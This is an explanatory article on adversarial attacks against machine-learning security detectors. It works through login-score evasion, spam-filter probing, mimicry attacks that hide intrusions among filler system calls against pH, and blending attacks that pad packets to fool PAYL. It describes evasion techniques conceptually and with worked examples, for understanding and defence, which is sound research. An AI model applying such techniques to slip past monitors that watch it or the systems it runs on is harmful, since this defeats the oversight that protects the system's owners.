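# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning security detectors: how intruders and impostors are made to look genuine

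## What learned security detectors do and why attackers adapt to them

A security detector labels events as genuine or hostile. An event can be a network packet, a program, a login or a face in front of a camera. Many detectors now use machine learning, in which an algorithm derives a rule for judging new events from a large number of past ones. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately changes the data that reaches the detector to make it mislabel an event. An intruder might reshape malicious network traffic to resemble ordinary web browsing. An impostor with a stolen password might copy the victim's browser settings before logging in.

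Research on these attacks goes back more than twenty years. By 2014, researchers had already beaten spam filters with altered emails and fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints. People often date the field to an experiment that year, which showed that tiny changes to a picture could fool an image-recognition network. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's history, describes that dating as a misconception.

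### Signatures, anomalies and labelled examples

Much of the early work concerned intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer or a network for signs of attack and raise alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguished two strategies for building them. One is signature detection, in which engineers define bad behaviour in advance and the system searches for it. A signature might be a run of bytes that a known worm always sends. The method is quick and precise on known attacks but misses those nobody has described yet.

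An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like for a particular machine or user and flags whatever departs from it. It can therefore catch a new kind of attack, or an employee who misuses access that the company granted. It also raises more false alarms, because plenty of unusual behaviour is innocent.

Supervised detection uses labelled examples of both classes. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) describe a network detector trained on events labelled "normal" or "intrusion", where the algorithm selects the function that best predicts the labels. Such a detector can recognise variants of the attacks in its training set, but its performance on something quite different is uncertain.

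The detection method affects what an attacker has to do. An attacker can evade a signature by avoiding one pattern, but has to stay close to normal activity to evade an anomaly detector. A supervised detector draws a boundary between genuine and malicious examples, and an event can land on the genuine side without looking much like anything a genuine user does.

Access control, the other large use of learned detectors, checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A login check compares a new login with the account's history, and a biometric system compares a face or a fingerprint with the one the owner enrolled. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) treats access control and intrusion detection as instances of the same problem, because a person who presents a fake fingerprint and a person who modifies malicious packets are both manipulating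 the input to a classifier. In practice, an intrusion alert usually goes to an analyst, who may look at it hours later, whereas a login check has to accept or reject the attempt immediately, and the impostor sees the result.

### From an event to a verdict

Suppose a webmail company wants to catch people who log in with stolen passwords. When someone enters the right password, the company's servers record the network address the connection came from, the browser's description of itself, and the time. Software turns this raw data into features, the measured properties that the detector uses. Imagine there are only three yes-or-no features: whether the device is new for this account, whether the country is new, and whether the owner rarely logs in at that hour.

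The detector scores each login by adding 3 points for a new device, 2 for a new country and 1 for an odd hour. The company has also chosen a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm or a challenge instead of accepting the event. In this example, the detector blocks any login that scores 4 or more.

An impostor tries a stolen password from a laptop abroad, at an hour when the owner is often online. The device and country are both new, so the score is 3 + 2 = 5 and the detector blocks the login. The impostor tries again over a connection that comes out in the owner's country. The country feature drops to zero, the score falls to 3, and the detector allows the login. The user is still an impostor on an unknown laptop, but the detector uses only three measurements, and changing one of them lowered the score enough.

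Real detectors use many more features, but many work this way. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) study linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight and compare the weighted sum with a threshold. Many spam filters are linear classifiers, and the ones Lowd and Meek trained had almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. A neural network replaces the addition with a far more complicated calculation, and an anomaly detector's score measures distance from normal activity. Both usually still end by comparing a number with a threshold.

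### Why security attracts adversaries

Attackers benefit when a security detector classifies their activity as genuine, because this opens the account or lets the malicious program run. In most other uses of machine learning, the things being classified, such as cats in photographs, have no stake in the result. Attackers who are stopped by a detector try something else.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this reaction as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own gains and losses. The adversary gains when a hostile item passes and loses something with every change it makes to that item. It therefore looks for the changes that will get the item through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

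One study tested spam classifiers on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The baseline was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. It missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when a simulated spammer could add as many as 20 words to each message, without removing any of the sales pitch. When the classifier was given a model of what the spammer would do, it missed 93.

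That last encouraging result depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the simulated spammer makes exactly the changes the improved classifier expects. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides play repeated rounds, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The words that spammers borrowed from innocent mail came to indicate spam, so the spammers dropped them, and eventually the same words looked innocent again.

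Attackers also make the usual way of testing a detector unreliable. Many learning methods assume that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning* and point out that an attacker with some control over the data can easily break it. A standard test measures accuracy on a held-out part of the collected data. Biggio and colleagues explain that such a test cannot estimate how the detector will do under attack, because the held-out events come from the same distribution as the rest. A score of 99% measures performance against people who had never encountered the detector.

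Regular retraining may not solve this problem. There are established methods for data that change over time, a problem known as concept drift, but Dalvi and colleagues object that these methods do not let the change depend on the classifier. Spammers change their messages to get past the filter, whereas a shop's customers may want different coats every winter but do not choose them to make the shop's sales forecast wrong.

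Attackers can often retry easily, too. If a detector stops 99% of hostile attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. An account may lock after a few failures, which helps the defender, but each failure may also teach the attacker something. A message such as "Request denied" is feedback, and Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker could use it to map out which inputs a detector accepts. They added that if a detector is publicly available, attackers can test their intrusions on it in advance. This kind of probing is hard to forbid because, as Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, it requires only the access to which any genuine user is entitled.

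### Kinds of attack

The two papers by Barreno and his Berkeley colleagues also supplied the classification that most later work builds on. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker influences the detector's training or only the inputs to a trained detector, and by whether the attacker wants the detector to miss attacks or raise false alarms. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The aim is a missed attack | The aim is false alarms |
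|---|---|---|
| **The attacker influences training** | Send harmless messages that resemble a planned spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept it | Put ordinary words into spam, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
| **The attacker changes only inputs** | Reword a spam message until the existing filter accepts it | Send intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, so that the system blocks that computer |

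Barreno and colleagues call attacks on training "causative" and attacks through inputs alone "exploratory". The more common names today are poisoning and evasion. A poisoning attack feeds a detector data that makes it learn the wrong boundary, and an evasion attack changes an input so that a trained detector wrongly accepts it. A mimicry attack is an evasion attack that copies the patterns of normal activity while still doing harm.

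The Berkeley classification also sorts attacks by how particular the attacker is about the target. An attacker who wants to read one politician's email has to get past the detector on that account, while one who wants any mailbox for sending spam can try thousands and use whichever ones they get into. A detector that is adequate against the first attacker may be nearly useless against the second.

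The scheme has held up well. The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment, and it adds attacks on privacy, such as extracting a model's training data. NIST also notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the mathematical proofs of security under stated conditions that some modern cryptography has. Engineers therefore mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

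### Evasion as an optimisation problem

It is possible to state evasion quite precisely. Let *x* be the features of the event that the attacker would ideally send, *x′* the features of an altered version, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) the cost of getting from one to the other. Let *f* be the detector, and let *H* be the set of events that still achieve the attack. The attacker's problem is then:

> minimise *c*(*x*, *x′*) over *x′*, subject to *f*(*x′*) = genuine and *x′* ∈ *H*.

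Cost here can mean money, time or a less effective attack. For example, a spam message that avoids every suspicious word may sell fewer watches. Requiring *x′* to belong to *H* rules out trivial answers such as an empty email, which will pass almost any filter but is of no use to a spammer. If even the lowest-cost *x′* costs more than a successful attack is worth, a rational attacker gives up.

In the login example, suppose the impostor from abroad also logs in at an odd hour. The detector adds 3 for the unknown device, 2 for the country and 1 for the hour, giving a score of 6. Imitating the owner's device would take 5 units of effort, matching the country 1, and waiting for a normal hour 1. Matching the country alone is no longer enough, since it leaves a score of 4, which the detector still blocks. Imitating the device would bring the score down to 3. Matching the country and waiting would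 do the same with only 2 units of effort, so that is the attacker's best choice, even though it leaves the most suspicious feature, the unknown device, unchanged.

A company can therefore protect an account without making evasion impossible. If the account is worth 1.5 units to the impostor, it is enough that the cheapest way to evade the detector costs 2. But defenders rarely know either number, and both can change when somebody starts selling a tool that makes one of the steps cheaper.

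With thousands of features, finding the exact minimum can be hard in theory. Dalvi and colleagues show that for naive Bayes it is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items that reach a given total value with the least total weight. No fast exact method is known for this problem. That gave little protection, because a close approximation was easy to compute, taking less than 5 milliseconds per email on average in the word-adding experiment.

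The spammer in that experiment knew the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn just by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. They proved that an attacker facing a linear classifier can find close to the smallest change that evades it, using a number of queries that grows only moderately with the number of features. When the features are yes-or-no and every change counts equally, their method never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes.

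They then tried it on filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The simulated attacker did not know the filters' features and worked from a list of 1,000 common English words. Against a naive Bayes filter, the median successful disguise took 34 changed words and about 25,000 queries. Against a maximum entropy filter, it took 12 words and about 10,000 queries. Depending on the filter, between 16% and 28% of runs failed because they never found a first change that affected the verdict.

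How serious this threat is depends on the detector. A spammer with a test account can send 10,000 trial messages fairly easily. Someone guessing at a login check may get only five tries before the account locks, so they would need either much better prior knowledge or another copy of the detector to practise on. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and made little effort to save queries, so a more efficient method might need fewer than they counted.

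### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the detector's internals, and black-box if the attacker does not know them and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' work had white-box knowledge. The spammer in Lowd and Meek's work had nearly black-box knowledge, but also had a good idea of which words might matter.

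Many real situations lie in between, and Biggio and colleagues suggest listing separately what the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained detector's parameters and the feedback it gives. An attacker who knows some of these can train a surrogate model to stand in for the real detector, hoping that whatever fools the surrogate will also fool the detector. The attacker can then practise on the surrogate without the defender seeing the failed attempts.

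The formal statement above is about features, the numbers a detector takes as input. In practice, an attacker sends packets or a file, or holds a face up to a camera, and the defender's software computes the features from that. In a feature-space attack, an experimenter edits the features directly, while in a problem-space attack, someone changes the real object and the software computes the features from it.

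In a feature-space attack on the login detector, someone changes "new country" from 1 to 0 in the table of recorded logins and runs the detector again. A problem-space attack requires making a connection that really does arrive from the right country. Routing the connection differently may also slow it down, which changes a second feature if the company measures delay. Biggio and colleagues therefore require a realistic model of an attacker to account for the links between features and to allow only changes that leave the malicious object working. Lowd and Meek said they had set this problem aside, acknowledging that in some domains an attacker may struggle to construct an object with the chosen features. A feature-space attack shows that the detector would accept a certain combination of numbers. It does not show that a working attack can produce them, which is often the harder question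 with network traffic.

### Rare attacks and loose thresholds

The impostor with a score of 3 got in because the webmail company blocks only at 4. Blocking at 3 would have stopped that login, but it would also have blocked every owner who buys a new phone and every traveller who checks email from a foreign hotel in the middle of the night.

Take a detector that processes 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 99% of attacks, and its false positive rate, the share of genuine events that it wrongly flags as hostile, is 1%. It raises 99 true alarms. But there are 999,900 genuine events, and 1% of those is 9,999 false alarms. The probability that a given alarm is real is

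> 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1%. An analyst who works through a hundred alarms can expect to find about one attack.

Axelsson brought this argument into intrusion detection, using a medical example with the same proportions, in which a test is 99% accurate and the disease affects one person in 10,000. People tend to guess that a positive result means they are almost certainly ill, because they ignore how rare the disease is. This error is the base-rate fallacy of the title. Axelsson also considered a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

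So the false positive rate matters far more here than the detection rate. In the example with a million events, a perfect detection rate would add one true alarm. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms, and roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But unless the company finds better features, it has to raise the threshold to cut false positives, and attacks that scored just above the old threshold will then pass.

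Spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues show the trade-off between blocking legitimate email and missing spam. They trained a naive Bayes filter with different penalties for blocking a legitimate email. With a penalty of 10, the filter blocked 2 legitimate emails and missed 94 spam messages, while with a penalty of 1,000 it blocked 1 and missed 165. Avoiding one false alarm therefore let through 71 more spam messages, even before any spammer had reacted to the filter.

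*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly two to thirteen a day. Almost half of the alerts correctly matched activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, so more accurate matching would not have removed them.

False alarms are also one reason learned detectors spread slowly. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators were reluctant to use anomaly detectors despite extensive research on them. A bad film recommendation does little harm, but in intrusion detection each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be very expensive. Sommer and Paxson also noted that normal traffic varies enormously, that it is difficult to explain what an alarm means, and that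 good test data is lacking. According to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), most of these problems remain. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeated earlier experiments under more conservative conditions and found detection substantially worse than the published results.

Operators who cannot get a better detector make do with a more tolerant one. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured how this tolerance builds up in a large public collection of detection rules. The rules are hand-written rather than learned, but false alarms put the same pressure on their maintainers. When a rule raises too many, a maintainer adds an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular circumstance. Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An exclusion had an 87% chance of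 still being in force three years after it was added. Many are easy to exploit. Of the exclusions that refer to a file's location or name, an attacker could satisfy 64% by choosing a suitable filename, without special privileges on the machine.

Each of those exclusions probably made sense to the person who wrote it. Together they leave room for an attacker, just as the scores from 0 to 3 do for the impostor at the webmail company. A defender may not want to close all of that room, even where the false alarms would be bearable. Sethi and colleagues point out that a detector that accepts only a very narrow range of activity as genuine is harder to evade, but that any attack that does evade it has to look almost exactly like a genuine event. The defender then has trouble noticing the attack and, when retraining the detector, has little in the data to distinguish the attacker's events from everyone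 else's.

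## Hiding an attack among normal system calls

If a detector is simple enough, researchers can calculate whether an attacker could hide from it. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, did this for pH, a detector that runs on a single computer and learns how each program normally behaves. They modified an attack that pH detected so that it matched the learned behaviour completely and still had a similar effect.

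### What pH learns

A program must ask the operating system to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. Each request is a system call, and Unix systems have about 200 kinds. An intruder who takes over a program can do little damage to the rest of the computer without making system calls, so a good place to look for attacks is the program's trace, the ordered list of its calls.

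Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed learning what normal traces look like, much as an immune system learns to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. Whole traces vary too much to be useful, but short runs of consecutive calls were very regular. The mail program sendmail made more than 1.5 million calls while handling 112 test messages, yet the database built from them had only about 1,500 entries and covered roughly one in two million of the possible patterns. An attack that made sendmail do something unusual would therefore probably produce patterns outside the database.

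The method ignores a call's arguments, such as which file to open. Forrest and colleagues left them out to see how well a simple definition of normal behaviour would work.

pH, which Somayaji and Forrest (2000) described in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, applies this method inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. By default it considers six consecutive calls at a time. It also acts on what it finds. If *m* of a program's last 128 calls were anomalous, pH delays the next one by an amount proportional to 2*ᵐ*. A single false alarm therefore costs almost nothing, while twenty anomalies multiply the delay by about a million and in effect freeze the program. In Somayaji and Forrest's tests, delays seriously hampered three different attacks, and pH stopped all three once it could also prevent a suspicious program from starting another one.

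### When a hidden attack exists

Wagner and Soto reduced evasion to a question about two sets. Let *A* be the set of traces that the monitor accepts without an alarm, and let *M* be the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. The attacker can evade the monitor exactly when some trace belongs to both:

> *A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅.

This is the optimisation problem from the previous section without the costs. *M* corresponds to *H*, the events that still achieve the attack, and we only need to determine whether the detector accepts any of them.

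Both sets can be infinite, because a trace can have any length, but a finite automaton can describe each one. An automaton has a limited number of states and moves between them as it reads a sequence. For a monitor that checks runs of six calls, the state is the last five calls. If these and the next call form a run in the database, the automaton moves to the state for the latest five calls. Otherwise it enters an alarm state and stays there. *A* contains every trace that avoids the alarm state. The automaton for *M* only needs to track how much of the attack is complete.

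A search program can then run the two automata side by side. It starts from the calls the monitored program made just before the attacker took control, and it follows every next call the monitor would accept. If it reaches a state in which the attack is complete, the path it took is a hidden attack. If it runs out of new states, *M* contains no hidden attack. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the automaton for *A* had a few thousand states and the one for *M* about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second. A monitor that tolerates a few mismatches makes the search only slightly bigger. If the alarm comes at the seventh mismatch, for example, each state also needs a mismatch count from 0 to 6.

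*M* would be small if an attacker had to make the calls of the attack one straight after another. But Wagner and Soto realised that almost any system call can serve as harmless filler. Some calls have no lasting effect anyway, and most others fail if the program supplies an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that does not exist. Every monitor they knew of recorded that a program had made a call but ignored whether it succeeded. There were only a few exceptions, such as the call that ends the program. If *N* is the set of filler calls and the attack consists of *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *mₙ*, then *M* includes every trace of the form

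> *N*\* *m*₁ *N*\* *m*₂ *N*\* … *N*\* *mₙ* *N*\*,

where *N*\* stands for any number of filler calls, including none. The attacker can enlarge *M* further by reordering calls or replacing one with another that does the same job.

### An example with runs of two

For example, a monitor might check runs of two calls instead of six. The program it protects opens a settings file, closes it, and then writes a line to a log that was already open. The program's normal trace is "open, close, write", so the database contains "open, close" and "close, write".

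An intruder who has taken over the program wants to open a protected file and write to it. The pair "open, write" is not in the database, so the direct attack raises an alarm. The intruder therefore adds a "close" between the two calls. This "close" doesn't refer to any open file, so it fails and the protected file stays open for the write.

| Call | Pair that the monitor checks | In the database? | Progress of the attack |
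|---|---|---|---|
| open | none yet | – | The protected file is open |
| close (fails) | open, close | Yes | No change |
| write | close, write | Yes | Complete |

The monitor has now accepted an attack that contains the forbidden step. Checking runs of three calls would not help, because the program's normal trace contains the same three in the same order. The attack differs from the normal trace in which files the calls refer to and in whether the "close" succeeds, and the monitor records neither.

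### The experiment on pH

Wagner and Soto chose pH because it was the only working detector of this kind whose full source code they could obtain. They trained it on a file server program over two days, while the server handled hundreds of large downloads. Then they picked a published attack on that program, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it.

After taking control of the server, the attack made 15 system calls. Nine of these were identical calls to move up a directory, which a single call could replace. The researchers allowed any amount of filler between the remaining calls and searched for a version that would match normal behaviour, but found none. The normal runs in the detector's database never reached three of the calls, which create a directory, duplicate a file handle and start another program, so adding filler could not disguise them.

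They then changed the attack by hand. The original gave the intruder an interactive command line, which meant starting another program. The new version instead added an administrator account to the computer's password file, and used an existing directory rather than creating one. This time the search found a trace with zero mismatches. The trace is more than 130 calls long, and only eight of them belong to the attack. The search took a few hours once the software was written.

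Because there were no mismatches, changing pH's alarm threshold would have made no difference. This is a stronger result than scoring just under the limit, as the impostor with a score of 3 did in the login example.

Wagner and Soto checked the trace against the learned database with stide, a related detector that stores complete runs of six calls. pH stores only pairs, recording which call came one place before another, two places before, and so on. A trace made entirely of known runs contains only known pairs, so a trace that passes stide should pass pH as well. The check is convincing evidence that pH would accept the trace, but Wagner and Soto did not build the trace into a working attack or run it against a computer that pH was protecting. Whether an intruder could fit such a long series of calls into a real attack therefore remains open.

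### How far the result reaches

Wagner and Soto tested one attack on one server program, with one detector and one installation of Linux. They said that the result showed there was a risk but not how large it was. Training the detector only on downloads probably made the attack harder to hide, if anything, because more varied use would have added runs to the database, and a larger *A* can only make the overlap larger.

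Wagner and Soto also assumed that the attacker knows the database. Forrest and colleagues had conjectured that most systems would have their own database because they are configured and used differently. Wagner and Soto replied that software of the same version behaves much the same everywhere, and that an attacker could collect databases from several similar machines and use only the runs common to all of them. This is plausible for a standard server, but they did not test it.

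Their most doubtful assumption is that the attacker can take control undetected. Exploiting a programming flaw need not involve any system call, but getting a program to the flaw, for instance by sending it malformed commands, may make it behave oddly before the attacker can choose its calls. This could matter a great deal against pH, since a cluster of early anomalies might freeze the program before the disguised calls begin.

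### Better monitors and new attacks on them

Wagner and Soto suggested that monitors check arguments and which calls fail. Inoue and Somayaji reviewed the responses of the next few years in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006). In 2003, Christopher Kruegel and others published a monitor that learned the normal arguments of each call. Filler calls often have strange arguments, and the monitor detected Wagner and Soto's attack. Its designers did not claim it would detect every mimicry attack.

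Other researchers recorded the call stack, which lists the functions a program is in the middle of running. A familiar call then looks suspicious if it comes from the wrong part of the program. Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi explain in *An Efficient Technique for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks* that an attacker could still forge the stack for one call, but control would then return to the program's own code. In 2005 Kruegel, who had previously worked on defences, joined Kirda and colleagues in showing how an attacker could regain control after each call and continue the attack, in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*.

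*A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson, 2008) describes a simpler attack, in which the attacker leaves the program running and tampers with the data it reads and writes. The program still makes its own system calls. The attacker does not gain a command line with administrator rights, but can steal financial information from a web server.

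Bruschi and colleagues tried to make normal traces unpredictable. They added code to the kernel that repeats some of the program's calls, without effect, in a pattern unknown to the attacker, and the monitor learns the altered traces. Calls from injected code are not repeated in this pattern, so they stand out. The added code slowed a test web server by 5.9%. The researchers say attacks like Kruegel's might still get through.

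Checking longer runs of calls is the most obvious improvement, because each filler call then has to fit with more of its neighbours, but it also causes more false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) measured this in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, using 12 days of normal traces from a server that looks up internet addresses.

| Calls considered at a time | False alarms a day, storing pairs (as pH does) | False alarms a day, storing complete runs (as stide does) |
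|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34.24 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 135.35 |
| 32 | 7.11 | 1,534.08 |

The database of pairs has far lower rates in this table because it accepts many more runs. With six calls at a time, the database of complete runs accepted 958 different runs, while the database of pairs accepted about 9.4 million, and an attacker can use any of the extra ones.

In their 2006 review, Inoue and Somayaji argued that the field had become too preoccupied with mimicry. Some of the monitors most resistant to it derived normal behaviour from the program's code instead of from watching the program run. These monitors raised no false alarms, but they accepted anything the code allowed, including a backdoor already in it. According to Inoue and Somayaji, mimicry could reasonably have disguised only one of the attacks in the original 1996 paper. The others misused code already in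 the program.

Somayaji had helped create pH, so he was partly defending his own work, but the trade-off is real. The count of old attacks is less persuasive, because nobody in 1996 had a reason to evade such monitors. Wagner and Soto noted that the script they used already included steps for escaping a common restriction on what a program can reach, whether or not the target had it. If monitors like pH had become equally common, attackers would probably have added mimicry in the same way.

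### Tests on recent detectors

Researchers still build detectors that learn from system calls, now usually with neural networks. The review *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (2026) describes one with a reported accuracy of 99.75%.

*A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (Tan, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four neural-network detectors against malware altered to evade them. The black-box attacker queries a detector, trains a surrogate model on its outputs, and uses the surrogate to choose where to insert harmless calls. These calls come from patterns common in benign programs and must be consistent with one another. For example, a program must not read a file it has already closed.

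The attack succeeded in an average of 67.5% of cases for Android programs and 59.3% for Linux system-call traces. Inserting calls at random positions succeeded in only 16.7% of the Linux cases. The attack lengthened the Linux traces by 18.5%, far less than Wagner and Soto needed, probably because pH checks every run of calls against a list, whereas a neural network produces an overall score that a few well-placed calls can shift. The attack still succeeded in 60.6% of cases on the Android data after one of the detectors was trained on examples of such attacks.

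Tan and colleagues also inserted calls into 80 published attack programs and compiled them, a step Wagner and Soto had left out, and all 80 got past the detectors. The detectors were research models trained on public data, however, and a complete security product may be harder to fool. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of similar attacks on Windows-style call sequences, found in preliminary experiments that deceiving the final classifier was not enough to evade the whole detection system.

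Another group of detectors links events into a graph that shows, for example, which program started another and which files each one touched. In 2023 researchers published a mimicry attack that surrounds malicious activity in such a graph with normal-looking activity, and several of these detectors were highly vulnerable to it. Newer detectors have done well against the same attack. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) tested a detector built on a language model. After the experimenters added 4,000 fake events, it found 14 malicious items instead of 15 and raised three false alarms instead of none. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection, and the detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) missed nothing but raised slightly more false alarms.

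These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because all three tests reused an attack designed for older detectors. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* acknowledges that such an attack is not directly suited to testing a detector like its own, which judges individual items and connections rather than the shape of a larger part of the graph. Wagner and Soto's attack worked because they built it from pH's database. A comparable test of the newer detectors would have to build each attack from what the target detector accepts as normal.

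## Making attack packets match normal byte statistics

An attacker who can collect some of the traffic a detector watches may be able to estimate what the detector treats as normal. In 2006, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology did this to PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. Their simulated attacker needed at most 40 packets.

### How PAYL scores a packet

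A network packet has headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, which holds the content as a string of bytes. Each byte has one of 256 values. In requests to a web server, most bytes stand for letters, digits and punctuation. An attack that carries machine code contains many byte values that rarely occur in such requests.

Wang and Stolfo, in *Anomalous Payload-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2004), based PAYL on this difference. During training, PAYL computes the mean frequency of each byte value and its standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies between packets. It keeps separate profiles for different services and packet lengths. It then scores a new packet by adding up its deviations from the profile:

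> score = Σᵢ |*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*| / (*σᵢ* + *α*)

Here *xᵢ* is the frequency of byte value *i* in the packet, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency in normal traffic. The smoothing constant *α* prevents division by zero when a value never occurred in training. A deviation counts for more if the byte's frequency is usually stable. PAYL raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

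Suppose there are only three symbols, a, b and c, with normal mean frequencies of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their standard deviations are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, and *α* is 0.01, so the denominators are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. Let the threshold be 5. An ordinary packet with six a's, two b's and two c's scores 0.1/0.10 + 0.05/0.05 + 0.05/0.05 = 3 and passes. An attack with one a, one b and eight c's scores 0.4/0.10 + 0.15/0.05 + 0.55/0.05 = 18, which exceeds the threshold.

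PAYL detected 57 of 97 attacks in a public test set with a false positive rate below 1% for each service, and it found the Code Red II worm in traffic to a Columbia University web server. Wang and Stolfo argued that it resisted mimicry because an attacker would not know the target's normal byte distribution, and would have to collect traffic for a long time and then work out how to pad the attack.

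### Re-encoding and padding

Attackers already had tools that encoded each copy of an attack differently, so that no fixed signature would match them all. PAYL could still detect these "polymorphic" attacks because they differed from normal traffic. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues set out to make the copies look normal as well. They assume an attacker who already controls a computer that communicates with the target's network. The attacker knows that the target uses PAYL, but not the exact profile or threshold.

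The attacker first collects some normal packets and computes a profile from them the same way PAYL does. The attacker then re-encodes the body of the attack, replacing its most frequent byte values with the most frequent ones in normal traffic, and adds padding until the packet's byte frequencies match the profile. A small decoder inside the attack restores the original content at the target.

In the three-symbol example, the eight c's become a's and the single a becomes a c:

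| Stage | a | b | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 1 | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| After re-encoding | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After padding | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Re-encoding halves the score, but the packet would still raise an alarm. Adding three b's and three c's brings the score to zero.

Fogla and colleagues worked out the least padding needed for an exact match. A text of length *L* has to grow to *δL*, where *δ* is the frequency of the most overused symbol after re-encoding, divided by that symbol's normal frequency. In the example, *δ* is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so ten symbols become 16. Without re-encoding, *δ* would be 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 and the packet would need 32 symbols.

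A real attack is harder to fit because the decoder and the bytes that trigger the software flaw must stay unencoded. The attacker subtracts the contribution of these bytes from the normal profile and fits the rest of the packet to what remains. Splitting the attack over several packets also helps, since each packet then has more room for padding.

### The test on PAYL

The researchers collected about 15 days of web traffic to their department in November 2004. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days (4,356,565 packets) and gave the simulated attacker only the last day. The attack exploited a published flaw in Microsoft's Windows Media Services. For comparison, they also disguised it with CLET, an existing tool that adds padding but does not replace bytes. They could set PAYL's thresholds to catch every CLET version, but the blended versions scored far below those thresholds.

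After 8 to 14 packets, depending on packet length, further packets barely changed the attacker's profile. For a version of PAYL that counts pairs of adjacent bytes, this took 18 to 40 packets. The profile could still differ somewhat from PAYL's, but the attacker only needed a score below the threshold. Wang and Stolfo were therefore wrong, at least for this server, to expect that an attacker would have to collect traffic for a long time.

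Fogla and colleagues then varied the threshold and counted how many packets the attacker needed to spread the attack over. They tried both one encoding for the whole attack and a separate encoding for each packet. The table gives the better of the two results, first for single bytes and then for byte pairs.

| False positive rate | 418-byte packets | 730-byte packets | 1,460-byte packets |
|---|---|---|---|
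| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Even at a false positive rate of 10%, the attack needed only five packets of 730 bytes. No operator could work with that rate, because the department received about 311,000 packets a day and would have had some 31,000 false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, which would still produce about 300 false alarms a day, the attack fitted into a single large packet.

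These results are PAYL's scores for the packets, not a count of servers broken into, and they come from the first version of PAYL. A later version kept several profiles for each packet length. Fogla and colleagues expected that an attacker would only need to collect more traffic to beat it, but they did not test this. They acknowledged that a detector that looks for executable code in packets might catch the blended attack.

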